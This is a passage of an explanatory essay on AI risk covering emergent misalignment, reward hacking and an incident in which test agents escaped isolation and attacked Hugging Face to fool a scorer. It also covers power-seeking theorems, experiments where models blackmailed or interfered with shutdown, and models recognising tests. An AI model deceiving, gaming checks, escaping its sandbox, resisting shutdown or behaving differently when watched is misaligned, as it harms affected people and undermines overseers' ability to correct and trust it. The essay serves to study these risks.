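The effect also occurs with training data other than code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance. A model trained on bad car advice, when asked for ways to make money fast, suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than absurd advice. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers had a similar effect, even though the model saw no bad examples. Training on just 200 harmless examples was enough to remove the misalignment that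 insecure code had caused. Finding the bad data beforehand may be harder, because training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned, as Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic showed in October 2026.

### Why a narrow lesson might spread

A model trained to write insecure code could learn only that, or it could learn to behave badly in general, which also produces insecure code. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo et al., 2026) found that both solutions exist inside a model, but that the general one fits the training examples better and is more robust to small disturbances. Adding a penalty to the training produced the narrow solution.

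Wang and colleagues looked for the general solution in GPT-4o's internal activity. They found a pattern that became more active after training on bad advice, and named it the toxic persona. Artificially strengthening the pattern made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. On this account, a model learns to imitate many characters from its pre-training text, and the bad examples bring out one of the nastier ones.

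Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, think talk of an evil persona is misleading. They measured how similar 822 test questions were to the fine-tuning examples, as represented inside the model before fine-tuning. The less similar a question was, the less harmful the model's answer tended to be after fine-tuning, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm. Models simply told to play an evil character showed no such pattern. Recasting advice as code, or code as advice, cut the rate of misaligned answers by about half on average, although the content was the same. If Li and colleagues are right, misalignment spreads through ordinary generalisation to similar questions, and developers might be able to predict the spread before they train. Fine-tuning would still change a model's behaviour in situations where nobody intended it to.

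The size of the effect is also uncertain. *Position* (2026), which argues that this kind of research needs stronger evidence, describes a model fine-tuned on odd but harmless tastes. By the usual test, 54 of its 918 coherent answers, or about 6%, were misaligned. Another study, which used deliberately bad code, found about 4%. Domingues and colleagues warn that such rates depend on the questions, the grading model and the cut-off for counting an answer as misaligned. They built a larger test of 3,202 items covering eight kinds of misbehaviour, and ran it on eight models and thirteen sets of training data. Models fine-tuned on harmless answers to the same prompts showed almost no change, which is good evidence that the effect is real. But models with the same overall rate often misbehaved in quite different ways, and the cause is still disputed.

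### From cheating on tests to wider misalignment

Developers do not normally train models on bad advice, but they do train them using imperfect scores. Anthropic's November 2025 study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, tested whether learning to exploit such scores could have the same effect. The researchers told a model how to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real coding environments Anthropic had used to develop its Claude models. According to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*, every measure of misalignment rose sharply when the model learned to cheat. The model also sabotaged safety research and pretended to be aligned, without being trained to do either.

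Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, independently replicated the main finding in a different model, Llama 3.3. They gave it 103 programming problems with incorrect tests and hints about how to pass without solving the problem. By the end of training, the runs that learned to cheat were cheating almost every time. They then put the models in situations unrelated to programming. In one, the model works as a trading assistant and learns that the firm will expand its role if one more human manager is caught breaking the rules, which gives it a reason to frame somebody. Misalignment rose as the models learned to cheat, and it did not rise in runs that never learned to.

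A change to the instructions prevented most of the spread. When Jose and Stastny told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but its misalignment scores stayed close to those of models that had never learned to cheat. Anthropic had found the same. This fits with Betley and colleagues' educational control, because cheating with permission doesn't suggest a general willingness to break rules. The remedy may not be reliable, since another replication, by Golechha and colleagues, found no measurable benefit.

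Both studies helped the model cheat, so they provide little evidence of how often ordinary training would teach it to. Cheating can also lead to different kinds of misbehaviour. When Wang and colleagues let a model cheat on real coding tasks, it became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but not broadly misaligned.

### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. It intended the agents to work separately and without internet access, but they found ways to communicate with each other and reach the internet. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face.

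Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. The agents could already produce answers, but expected the scorer to reject any they had obtained improperly. Early press reports had instead said that the agents were after the answers. The attack was reward hacking on a large scale. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that it was also futile, because the scorer OpenAI was using did not make the check the agents were worried about.

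Impossible tasks seem to have played a large part. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. OpenAI also found likely causes in training. During one run that contributed to the main model involved, agents increasingly probed out-of-bounds parts of their environment, and some got a reward for it. OpenAI believes the unauthorised cooperation came from training in which other agents had permission to work together, which would make it a case of goal misgeneralisation.

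People had chances to intervene earlier. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed agents communicating and using the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and the staff on duty decided the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI did not connect its agents to the attack until 20 July, about a week after the attack peaked. The known damage was small for an attack of this size. The agents took some internal data and four private code repositories from Hugging Face, and OpenAI says its own customers' data was not affected.

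The outside investigation was narrow. Wijk and colleagues, from the AI-risk research non-profits METR and Redwood Research, spent six days in total at OpenAI and looked mainly at 7 to 13 July. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their account, though they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from what they disclosed. They did not examine the earlier training or OpenAI's fixes, so OpenAI is the only source for how the agents came to behave this way. OpenAI has also not published the instructions it gave the agents, as Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. METR wants future investigators to be able to run the models themselves and search the training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

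The mildest reading is that the agents were only trying to finish their work. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent he had studied "wasn't trying to break things" and was fairly cautious. OpenAI's later tests give this reading some support, because they showed that the tendency to break into systems depended heavily on the setting. It could fall by a factor of more than 100 with the instructions and software that OpenAI uses for its public products. OpenAI still calls the incident a "warning shot".

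The mild reading does not easily explain why some agents helped one another. Wijk and colleagues found agents that risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group, which a system pursuing only its own score would not do. This behaviour is closer to the UN panel's more serious reading, that training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own. But the agents may also have picked up those goals from one another during the test, and investigators could not determine which explanation was right in the six days they had.

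Other agents have behaved similarly. By May 2026, METR had documented 44 cases at major developers in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Anthropic and Meta have since said that their models also broke into real systems during tests.

### Understanding an aim and holding it

Thorstad argues that examples such as the keys and the chests are weak evidence about advanced AI. They come from simple programs, whereas a language model is trained on text about nearly every subject, including what people value and what they mean by their instructions. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has imagined a superintelligent system that is asked to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everybody tumours so that it can run more trials. When Thorstad put this plan to GPT-4o, it refused, explaining that its goal would be to save lives without causing unnecessary harm. It also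 explained why collecting keys and ignoring chests would be a mistake. Thorstad expects such errors to become rarer as systems train on more kinds of situation, just as they become rarer in people with wider experience.

This is a good objection to one old fear, that a powerful machine would follow a badly worded order too literally. But a system can understand an aim without holding it, just as a student who cheats in an exam usually knows what the exam is for. A language model learns what people value because this helps it predict text. Whether it acts on that knowledge depends on what later training rewards. Thorstad tested GPT-4o's understanding by asking it what it would do. Betley and colleagues got the same model to recommend violence by training it on 6,000 examples of bad code.

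The experiments show that a model's conduct can change independently of its understanding. In Costa and Vicente's tests, insecure code sharply lowered the models' alignment scores but caused no detectable loss on a general knowledge exam. Jose and Stastny trained a model on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find faults. The model came to agree, and defended the view when challenged. If its stated beliefs had governed what it learned next, it should have been able to cheat without becoming misaligned, as models given permission to cheat did. Instead it became more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents.

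The most direct evidence comes from OpenAI's agents, one of which wrote in its reasoning that what it was doing was "arguably unauthorized" and might be risky, but went ahead to get the solution. Wijk and colleagues found that agents realised the attack was unethical and outside their task, and that over 90% of the 533 agents active on the shared channel as it took off quickly joined in.

Thorstad has a stronger argument about degree. A system that valued green tea slightly too much would be misaligned, but nobody would need to fear it. The argument for catastrophe depends on systems that care so little about human disempowerment that they would accept it to achieve another goal, and Thorstad finds no known case of misgeneralisation that comes close. The incident isn't one either. Some agents refused to take part. When one suggested emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, and raised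 an ethical concern about doing so, the idea was rejected. A chatbot that calls for human eradication in answer to a question has not formed a plan to carry it out, and training on a few hundred harmless examples may be enough to stop it giving such answers.

There is now good evidence that training can produce aims nobody intended, and that a system's understanding of right and wrong does not reliably prevent it from acting on them. There is much weaker evidence that such aims last, or that they are extreme enough to threaten a society. But an aim does not have to be extreme to have wide effects. The agents at OpenAI were trying to pass a test, and some of them stopped working on it to gain access and information that might help the group later.

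## Why many different aims could lead to power-seeking

According to an old argument, even agents with modest aims will tend to seek power. Whatever an agent wants, it will usually do better with more resources and more freedom to act, and it can achieve little once someone has switched it off. If so, people could expect misaligned systems to seek power even without knowing what those systems want. Philosophers and computer scientists have since formalised the argument, but their theorems support less than its early defenders claimed.

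### Intelligence and final aims

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) distinguishes final aims, which an agent has for their own sake, from instrumental aims, which it pursues as a means to something else. His orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final aim. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A machine could excel at all three and have counting the grains of sand on a particular island as its only final aim.

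The thesis is about what is possible, and does not imply that strange aims are likely or that developers could easily give a machine whatever aim they chose. Some philosophers believe that a fully rational being would recognise moral truths and be moved by them. Bostrom answers that a machine might lack the faculty this requires and still plan extremely well.

The philosopher Vincent Müller argues that this reasoning uses "intelligence" in two senses. On his reading, the claim that AI could outgrow human control is about general intelligence, while the orthogonality thesis is about a narrower, instrumental kind, so the two cannot be premises of one argument. His objection would be serious if a system had to be able to reflect on its own aims before it could become dangerous, but skill at planning may be enough to gain power, and Carlsmith's premises require little more than that.

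Omohundro (2008) argued in *The basic AI drives* that advanced AI systems with harmless aims could still behave harmfully, because nearly all of them would develop certain "drives" unless their designers counteracted them. Bostrom prefers to avoid the word, since it suggests an urge. Most people file tax returns, for example, but they do so for many different reasons and not from a drive to file. Bostrom's version, the instrumental convergence thesis, is that some means would improve an agent's chances of achieving a wide range of final aims in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

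### Means that serve most aims

Survival is the simplest case. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) describes a robot that wants only to win as many chess games as possible against good opponents. The robot can't win games while it is switched off, so it has a reason to stay on even if it doesn't fear death. Bostrom notes that this reason applies only to aims that extend into the future. It is also weaker for software that can copy itself, because another copy can carry on the work.

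The same robot has a reason to keep its aims unchanged. If someone reprogrammed it to play draughts, it would win fewer games of chess, which would be a loss by its present standards. Bostrom thinks keeping its aims matters more to a software agent than survival does, since a copy with different aims would be no use to it. An agent might still have reason to change its aims in some cases, for example by making keeping promises a final aim so that others will trust it enough to trade. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* goes further, arguing that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its aims at all.

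Resources such as energy, money and computing power are useful for almost anything, so even an agent with a limited aim may want more of them. Bostrom imagines one that wants exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep using resources to check its count again and again, as long as it didn't have to give up anything it cared about. But acquiring resources usually does mean giving something up, and an agent that faces equally powerful competitors, or lacks the technology to use what it has, may not find it worthwhile to gather more.

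Keeping options open is useful to an agent that does not yet know which course will turn out best. It is also useful more generally, because the more outcomes an agent can choose from, the better the best of them is likely to be. Mathematicians have made this idea precise.

### Counting preferences

Suppose an agent has to choose between two doors. The left door leads only to outcome A, while the right door lets the agent choose from B, C and D. If the agent's preferences are drawn at random, each outcome is equally likely to be its favourite, so it will go right three times in four. With 99 outcomes behind the right door, it would go right 99 times in a hundred. If outcome A is that the agent is switched off, most such agents will avoid it, although none of them has any special dislike of being switched off.

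Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, built a general theory on this kind of counting. Their agents live in a Markov decision process, a model in which an agent moves between a fixed set of states and collects a reward in each. The power of a state s is a measure of how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

Power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

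V*(s) is the most reward the agent could collect from s onwards, and R(s) is the reward for being in s. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent can no longer affect it. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, is how much the agent values reward at each step relative to the step before, and E is the average over reward functions. The fraction at the front keeps the result finite for very patient agents. If every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a state the agent can't leave has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. A state where the agent can either stay for good or move to one other state and stay there has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws.

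Turner and colleagues prove that if one state offers a copy of every option another offers, and perhaps more, it has at least as much power under most reward functions. They define "most" by taking any reward function, shuffling its rewards among the states in every possible way, and counting how many of the shuffled versions favour each side. They also prove that, under certain conditions, moving towards the larger set of options is the best choice for most reward functions. In the video game Pac-Man, being caught by a ghost leads to one final state, while staying alive keeps thousands of others within reach. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive if the agent cares about its long-run average reward, even though few of them resemble the game's own score.

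These proofs assume that agents act perfectly in a world with a finite number of states, all of which they can observe. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) relaxes the first assumption with a theorem about agents that fall short of the best possible result by no more than a set margin. A larger gap is that Turner and colleagues conjecture but do not prove that very patient agents would gather resources at everyone else's expense. They say that nobody yet understands formally when seeking power leads an agent to disempower others.

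### Power in decision trees

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) models an agent moving through a decision tree, which branches wherever the agent makes a choice or chance intervenes, and which ends in one of several outcomes. The agent assigns each outcome a value, called its utility, rather than accumulating rewards from state to state. Each plan gives every outcome a probability, and this set of probabilities is called a lottery. The agent follows the plan with the highest average utility. It has more power when it can choose from a wider range of lotteries.

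Tarsney draws the utilities at random to represent ignorance about the agent's aims. He assumes that any assignment of utilities to outcomes is as likely as one with the same values in a different order, that no assignment is ruled out in advance, and that the agent prefers some outcomes to others.

His positive result starts with branches that overlap. Suppose one branch lets the agent bring about A or B, and another lets it bring about A, B or C. If its favourite is C, which happens one time in three, it takes the larger branch. Otherwise both branches suit it equally well and it may as well toss a coin. It therefore takes the larger branch with this probability:

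1/3 + (2/3 × 1/2) = 2/3

Power matters here but is not decisive. The result is stronger when a branch improves the agent's prospects in every direction, as extra money or computing power might. Tarsney proves that a random agent is then practically certain to choose that branch, and would accept some small risk of a bad outcome to reach it.

Survival and information fit this account if we simplify slightly. A destroyed agent has only one lottery (a set of possible outcomes and their probabilities) left, and a surviving agent could usually get almost the same one by doing nothing. An agent can always ignore free information, so receiving it never removes options.

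But in nearly all real choices, each branch opens some possibilities and closes others. Tarsney proves that no ranking by power can cover all such cases and still predict what random agents will do. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. On one branch, the agent can rule out any single outcome, leaving an equal chance of the other three. On the other, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving each of the rest with a chance of 1/6. The table gives the average utility that two kinds of agent can expect.

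| Agent | Rule out one outcome | Raise the chance of one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one outcome worth 1, three worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The easy-to-please agent wants to avoid the one outcome it dislikes, and the hard-to-please agent wants a better chance of the one it likes. Neither branch offers more power in a sense that suits both agents. Predicting an agent's choice would therefore require knowing something about its aims, which the thesis was supposed to make unnecessary.

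The difficulty shrinks when an agent could gain absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No agent can do better than that, whatever it wants, and power that is nearly absolute is nearly as attractive. Tarsney concludes that the thesis predicts more about systems with a good chance of such power, unless they expect to do very well without it or would have to sacrifice too much to pursue it. It predicts much less about systems in a world like the present one, where even the most powerful people cannot hope for total control. The argument therefore depends heavily on how capable the systems are, and it is stronger for the superintelligence that MIRI describes than for the systems in Carlsmith's argument, which may face monitoring and rivals.

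### From useful to catastrophic

In stating his thesis, Bostrom goes in one sentence from what would help an agent to what agents are likely to pursue. Thorstad separates these two claims and adds a stronger one, which he thinks the argument for existential risk needs. He uses money as a comparison.

| Claim | The parallel with money | How far the theorems support it |
|---|---|---|
| Power would help agents with many different aims | Money helps people with most of their aims | Well, where one option clearly offers more than another |
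| Many intelligent agents will pursue power | Most people work for pay | Partly, if the cost is low and their aims resemble random draws |
| Many will pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity | Few people rob banks, and very few want to rule the world | Hardly at all, unless near-absolute power is within reach |

People don't rob banks partly because they fear getting caught, but also because they have other values. Thorstad argues that an agent may likewise have a use for more power but care too much about something else to take it. The theorems do not show how much weight a system gives to human interests.

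Thorstad also argues that Turner and colleagues' results do not address whether a system would try to disempower humanity. A system that was trying to do so would probably resist being switched off, but this does not show that it would try. Turner and colleagues' definition of power does not show this either, because an agent has power in their sense when it is well placed to achieve its aims, and those aims might include saving whales.

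In his most inventive objection, designers replace the agent's single switched-off state with "Dreamland", an enormous network of harmless states where the agent counts sheep and can never leave. Dreamland contains more options than the rest of the agent's world, so by Turner and colleagues' method most reward functions would favour going there. If that is a good prediction, designers have an easy way to make agents safe. If a clever agent would instead regard all the sheep-counting as much the same, then the number of states is not a good guide to its behaviour, and doesn't support the prediction that it will avoid being switched off either.

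The number of outcomes an option leaves open depends partly on how someone chooses to divide the world into states, which is a strong objection to treating the theorem as a forecast. The objection is weaker against Tarsney's result about branches that improve an agent's prospects in every direction, because that result compares what the agent can achieve and does not count states.

### Random aims without a love of survival

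In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that a superintelligence's desires would be drawn at random. He proves that, in a single choice between two acts with different expected consequences, random desires are equally likely to favour either act, even if one of them is seizing the world's resources. An agent that wants only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, for example, would be foolish to seize anything first, because that would delay the milk.

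Gallow does find three biases. First, with three or more acts to choose from, and some further assumptions, a random agent is somewhat more likely to choose one that leaves less to chance. In one illustration with three acts, the probabilities are 38%, 33% and 29%. Second, in many decisions an agent is more likely to keep its desires than to change them. Suppose it can either keep its desires and choose between two prizes later, or change its desires now so that it will take the first prize. Two of the three possible results involve keeping its desires, so if each result is equally likely to be the one it likes best, it will keep them two times in three. Third, agents tend to favour choices that lead to more choices.

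Gallow shows that this last bias is not always a bias towards survival. Suppose an agent can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of dying. Each time it survives, it gets the same choice again. Most of the plans open to it begin by playing, so a random agent will probably play. Gallow also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". People asked to name a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500 million than 456,034, but they are still unlikely to say 500 million.

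Gallow and Tarsney reach different conclusions partly because they describe outcomes differently. For Gallow, an outcome includes how the agent got there, so an agent may prefer a future in which it never took anyone's resources, even if everything else is the same. Two different acts then never lead to the same outcome, so Tarsney's simplest comparison, in which one branch offers every outcome that another does plus others, never applies. Gallow's description is more realistic, since people care about how they achieve things. Tarsney accepts that an agent might be averse to power, but replies that someone who knows nothing about its aims has no more reason to expect an aversion than an attraction.

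He also replies to both critics that the mathematics need not show power-seeking to be nearly certain, because an even chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power "would be more than enough to worry about". This is a reasonable standard for concern, though his theorems do not establish an even chance for real systems, and he doesn't say that they do. More power for one agent does not always mean less for another. In Tarsney's example, friends are ordering a pizza and each would happily go along with any toppings the others suggested, so all of them have complete power over the pizza. Agents compete for power only when they want different things and will not give way.

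### Trained systems are not random draws

An AI system's aims are not chosen at random. Thorstad imagines choosing between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. If the two values were swapped, he would rob her. That does not show he is law-abiding only by luck, because nothing in his upbringing made the swap likely. Adding blackmail and murder to his options would create more ways of assigning values that favour crime, but it would not make him more dangerous. He expects the same to be true of a superintelligence that has learned about morality from reasonably good data.

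Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but add that it may be hard to find one that gives no incentive for harmful power-seeking. The evidence is mixed on whether training makes such behaviour less likely than drawing a reward function at random would. Developers reward models for being helpful and for refusing harmful requests, which should produce systems far more restrained than random ones. But they also train agents to finish long and difficult tasks, where extra access, information and computing power often help. Training could then directly strengthen a habit of acquiring these things, and a system might keep the habit even when it no longer served any aim. Some of OpenAI's agents got rewards for out-of-bounds probing, which is consistent with this.

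Treating an AI's goals as a random draw is therefore a poor basis for either reassurance or alarm. Neither Gallow's equal odds nor Turner and colleagues' counts describe a trained agent. Gallow ends by calling for careful empirical work on what AI systems are likely to want, and whether they will want anything at all.

### Experiments on self-preservation

The best-known experiments date from 2025, and developers have since replaced most of the models involved. In *Agentic Misalignment*, researchers at Anthropic put 16 models from several companies to work in fictional firms. In one scenario, a model handling company email learned that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted blackmail in 96% of trials, and GPT-4.1 in 80%. The models did not resort to blackmail when the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and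 any conflict with the models' assigned goal.

That control shows that the threat and the conflict mattered, but not that the models were reasoning as the instrumental convergence thesis describes. Some attempted blackmail even when they learned that their replacement would pursue the same goal, though an agent that cared only about that goal would have had no reason to object to being replaced. The models may have valued their own survival, or they may have been continuing a familiar kind of story. The researchers acknowledged that the scenario put the threat and the compromising secret conspicuously close together and left the models few other options.

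Role-play is probably part of the explanation, but a result from the same study complicates it. When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test, it attempted blackmail in 55.1% of the trials where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was being tested. One might expect the reverse from a model that was knowingly acting out a fiction. However, the model may not have believed its stated conclusion, and it may have called the invented office real because it was more deeply in character.

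Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave models a series of simple maths problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they had finished. OpenAI's o3 model interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When told to allow the shutdown, it interfered in 7 of 100. In later tests on more models, the rate of interference depended heavily on the wording and placement of the instructions, and it rose when models were told that they would never run again.

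Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that the models were confused about whether to prioritise finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown. When they told the models explicitly that the shutdown took priority, the resistance disappeared in their tests. This is good evidence against a strong desire to survive. The behaviour fits instrumental convergence rather better, because under that thesis an agent should avoid being switched off when that would stop it finishing its work. But an agent that cared above all about finishing would have kept resisting after the instruction was clarified.

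The Hugging Face incident happened outside a staged experiment. Nobody wrote a scenario to tempt the agents, so their behaviour is harder to attribute to a leading prompt. The incident is an example of Thorstad's second claim, that agents will pursue power, but not of his third, because the agents showed no sign of wanting control over people.

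## Why a fault might not be corrected in time

An AI system that has picked up a bad goal, or even begun to seek power, will do little lasting harm if people notice and fix the fault in time. Most technologies became safe in this way. In January 1954 a Comet, the first jet airliner, broke up over the Mediterranean, killing all 35 people on board. The airline grounded its Comets, modified them without knowing what had gone wrong, and resumed flights in March. About two weeks later a second one broke up. The Comets then stayed on the ground while investigators put a fuselage in a water tank and varied the pressure until the metal cracked. Designers of later airliners learned from this to guard against metal fatigue.

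The repair depended on four conditions, and advanced AI could undermine each of them.

| Condition | With the Comet | How it could fail with advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Visible faults | Nobody could miss a crash | A system behaves well in tests and badly in use, or its work is too complex to check |
| Bounded damage | Each failure destroyed one aircraft | Many copies share a fault and act at once, or the damage is permanent |
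| Time to respond | The design stayed the same during the inquiry | More capable systems arrive before anyone understands the fault |
| Willingness to stop | The authorities kept the fleet on the ground, after a second crash | Rivals carry on, or too many people depend on the system |

People can learn from a failure only if they are still able to act afterwards. If MIRI is right about superintelligence, the first serious failure could leave no one able to correct it. Weaker systems would probably do limited damage at first, so the outcome would depend on whether people noticed the fault, had time to repair it and were willing to stop.

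### Systems that recognise a test

Developers look for faults largely by testing, which works only if a system behaves in the test as it would in use. OpenAI says its newer models can often detect when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). A model that recognises a test may give the answers its evaluators expect, even without a plan to deceive anyone. If training rewards good behaviour mostly in situations that look like tests, a model may learn to behave well only in those situations, which would be a case of goal misgeneralisation.

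Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of real tasks. If it behaved the same way in tests, 300 tests would have a 95% chance of catching the misbehaviour at least once. If it recognised nine in ten of them as tests and behaved perfectly in those, the chance would fall to 26%. Developers could run more tests, but they would first have to know that the model was recognising them.

OpenAI also monitors its models during training and internal use, and runs auditing agents that look for misbehaviour. Monitoring real work avoids the problem of unrealistic tests, but a fault may do some harm before anyone finds it. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties that let people catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than they expected.

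### Too much work to check

Even when a system does nothing to hide a fault, people may not be able to check all its work. Narayanan (2026), a computer scientist at Princeton, argues in *What will be left for us to work on?* that AI improves fastest at tasks where a computer can verify the result, so human effort moves from building things to judging them. AI is reducing the work of writing and debugging code, which was perhaps a third of a software engineer's job, but not the work of understanding code well enough to take responsibility for it. Narayanan finds this encouraging because it leaves people with jobs, but it is less encouraging for safety because the amount of work to check could grow much faster than the number of people able to check it.

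Narayanan's team also found that the accuracy of leading agents rose dramatically over about two years, while their reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. Agents with the same accuracy can differ in reliability. If an agent that succeeds 70% of the time always failed on the same kinds of task, people could stop giving it those tasks. If it failed 30% of the time on every kind of task, someone would have to check everything it did.

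The Chinese news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026) gives Anthropic's own figures on how it monitors its agents. Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions that its agents made in August 2026 and found that a live monitoring system had blocked about one in 47,000. A second system reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which roughly 50 go to a person. The software may choose those 50 very well, but a fault that it ranks as minor could go unnoticed for a long time.

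### AI that speeds up AI research

AI could also shorten the time available for repairs by helping to build its own successors. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) proposed ways for the public to track this. Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude could do most of a task from a high-level instruction while people only supervised. Claude did none of the measured work fully autonomously, but it at least collaborated on more than 90% of it.

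IT之家 explains that Anthropic based these figures on about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July, which it sorted into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated how automated they were. The estimate therefore relies on Anthropic's models to judge their own contribution. The rise since February is large enough that a moderate error would not reverse the trend.

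The share of the work that Claude led also doesn't measure how much faster research became. If that work took no time and everything else went at its old pace, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but probably not yet twice as fast.

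Faster research could spread faults and leave less time to fix them. A model that writes the code, training data and tests for its successor might pass on its own faults and fail to design a test that would reveal them. The Decoder reports Anthropic's warning that if AI systems improve themselves without human help, rare alignment faults could build on one another, becoming more common and harder to understand until people lose control of the systems. Anthropic has not observed this outcome.

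In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) doubt that such a future is close. They say most evidence of progress comes from tasks with easily verified results, whereas their own tests require open-ended research. Expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers that leading agents produced. Those first results date from the summer, and the group plans to repeat the tests with newer models. Even if agents remain poor at open-ended research, they could greatly speed up AI development, because much of that work is programming and running experiments with measurable results.

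### Repair time and doubling time

The length of task that AI can reliably complete has recently been doubling about every four months, down from seven, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, which cites METR's tracking. If people need t months to find and fix a fault, and capability doubles every d months, then by the time the repair is ready capability has grown by this factor:

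growth during the repair = 2^(t/d)

A developer could realistically take two months to find a fault and two more to fix it. OpenAI staff noticed unauthorised behaviour in late May 2026, nearly two months before the company connected its agents to the attack on Hugging Face. In August, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that its own agents had acted against real people during a cybersecurity test. It paused its riskiest tests, tightened internet access and introduced live monitoring. The institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October that most testing could resume.

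The table is an illustration and not a forecast.

| Time to find and fix the fault | Growth if capability doubles every 7 months | Growth if it doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.5 times | 2 times |
| 12 months | 3.3 times | 8 times |
| 24 months | 10.8 times | 64 times |

In the first row, a repair designed for one generation of systems still has a fair chance of suiting the next, but in the last row it would probably address a problem in systems that nobody uses any more. However, being able to do longer tasks does not necessarily make a system more dangerous, and the trend may slow. AI can also speed up repairs. If it cut a twelve-month repair to a little under seven months, that would offset the change from seven-month to four-month doubling, because the ratio t/d would stay the same. Software fixes might speed up that much, but new laws and agreements between governments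 probably would not.

### Rivals and dependence

Developers might find a fault in time and still go ahead. Carlsmith expected less careful developers to deploy risky systems and put pressure on others to follow. The risk grows with the number of developers. If ten companies each had an independent 5% chance of releasing a dangerous system, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Real companies watch one another, so one release could also make the next more likely.

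Governments may feel the same pressure. *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (Sinha, 2026) quotes President Trump telling the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that whoever wins at "super intelligence" wins. A government that believes this will treat a long pause as a defeat. Narayanan thinks the belief is wrong, because the economic rewards depend on how well a country uses AI over decades rather than on any single capability. His argument gives countries a reason to slow down, but they may still race if their governments don't accept it.

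A system also becomes harder to switch off as people come to rely on it. Narayanan describes a "dependence spiral", in which people use AI for tasks they haven't mastered and then lose what little skill they had. An organisation can lose skills in the same way by letting its experienced staff go. Suppose a hospital learns that its scheduling system has a fault with a 2% chance of causing £20 million of damage in the coming week, an expected loss of £400,000. If staff can do the scheduling by hand for an extra £100,000, the hospital should switch the system off. A few years later those staff have left and a week without the system costs £2 million, so the hospital has a financial reason to leave it on even though the fault is just as dangerous.

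### The case that there is time to adapt

*AI as Normal Technology*, which Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, sets out the main opposing view. They call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool people can shape and control, not a separate species that may become superintelligent. They also count technologies as important as electricity and the internet as normal.

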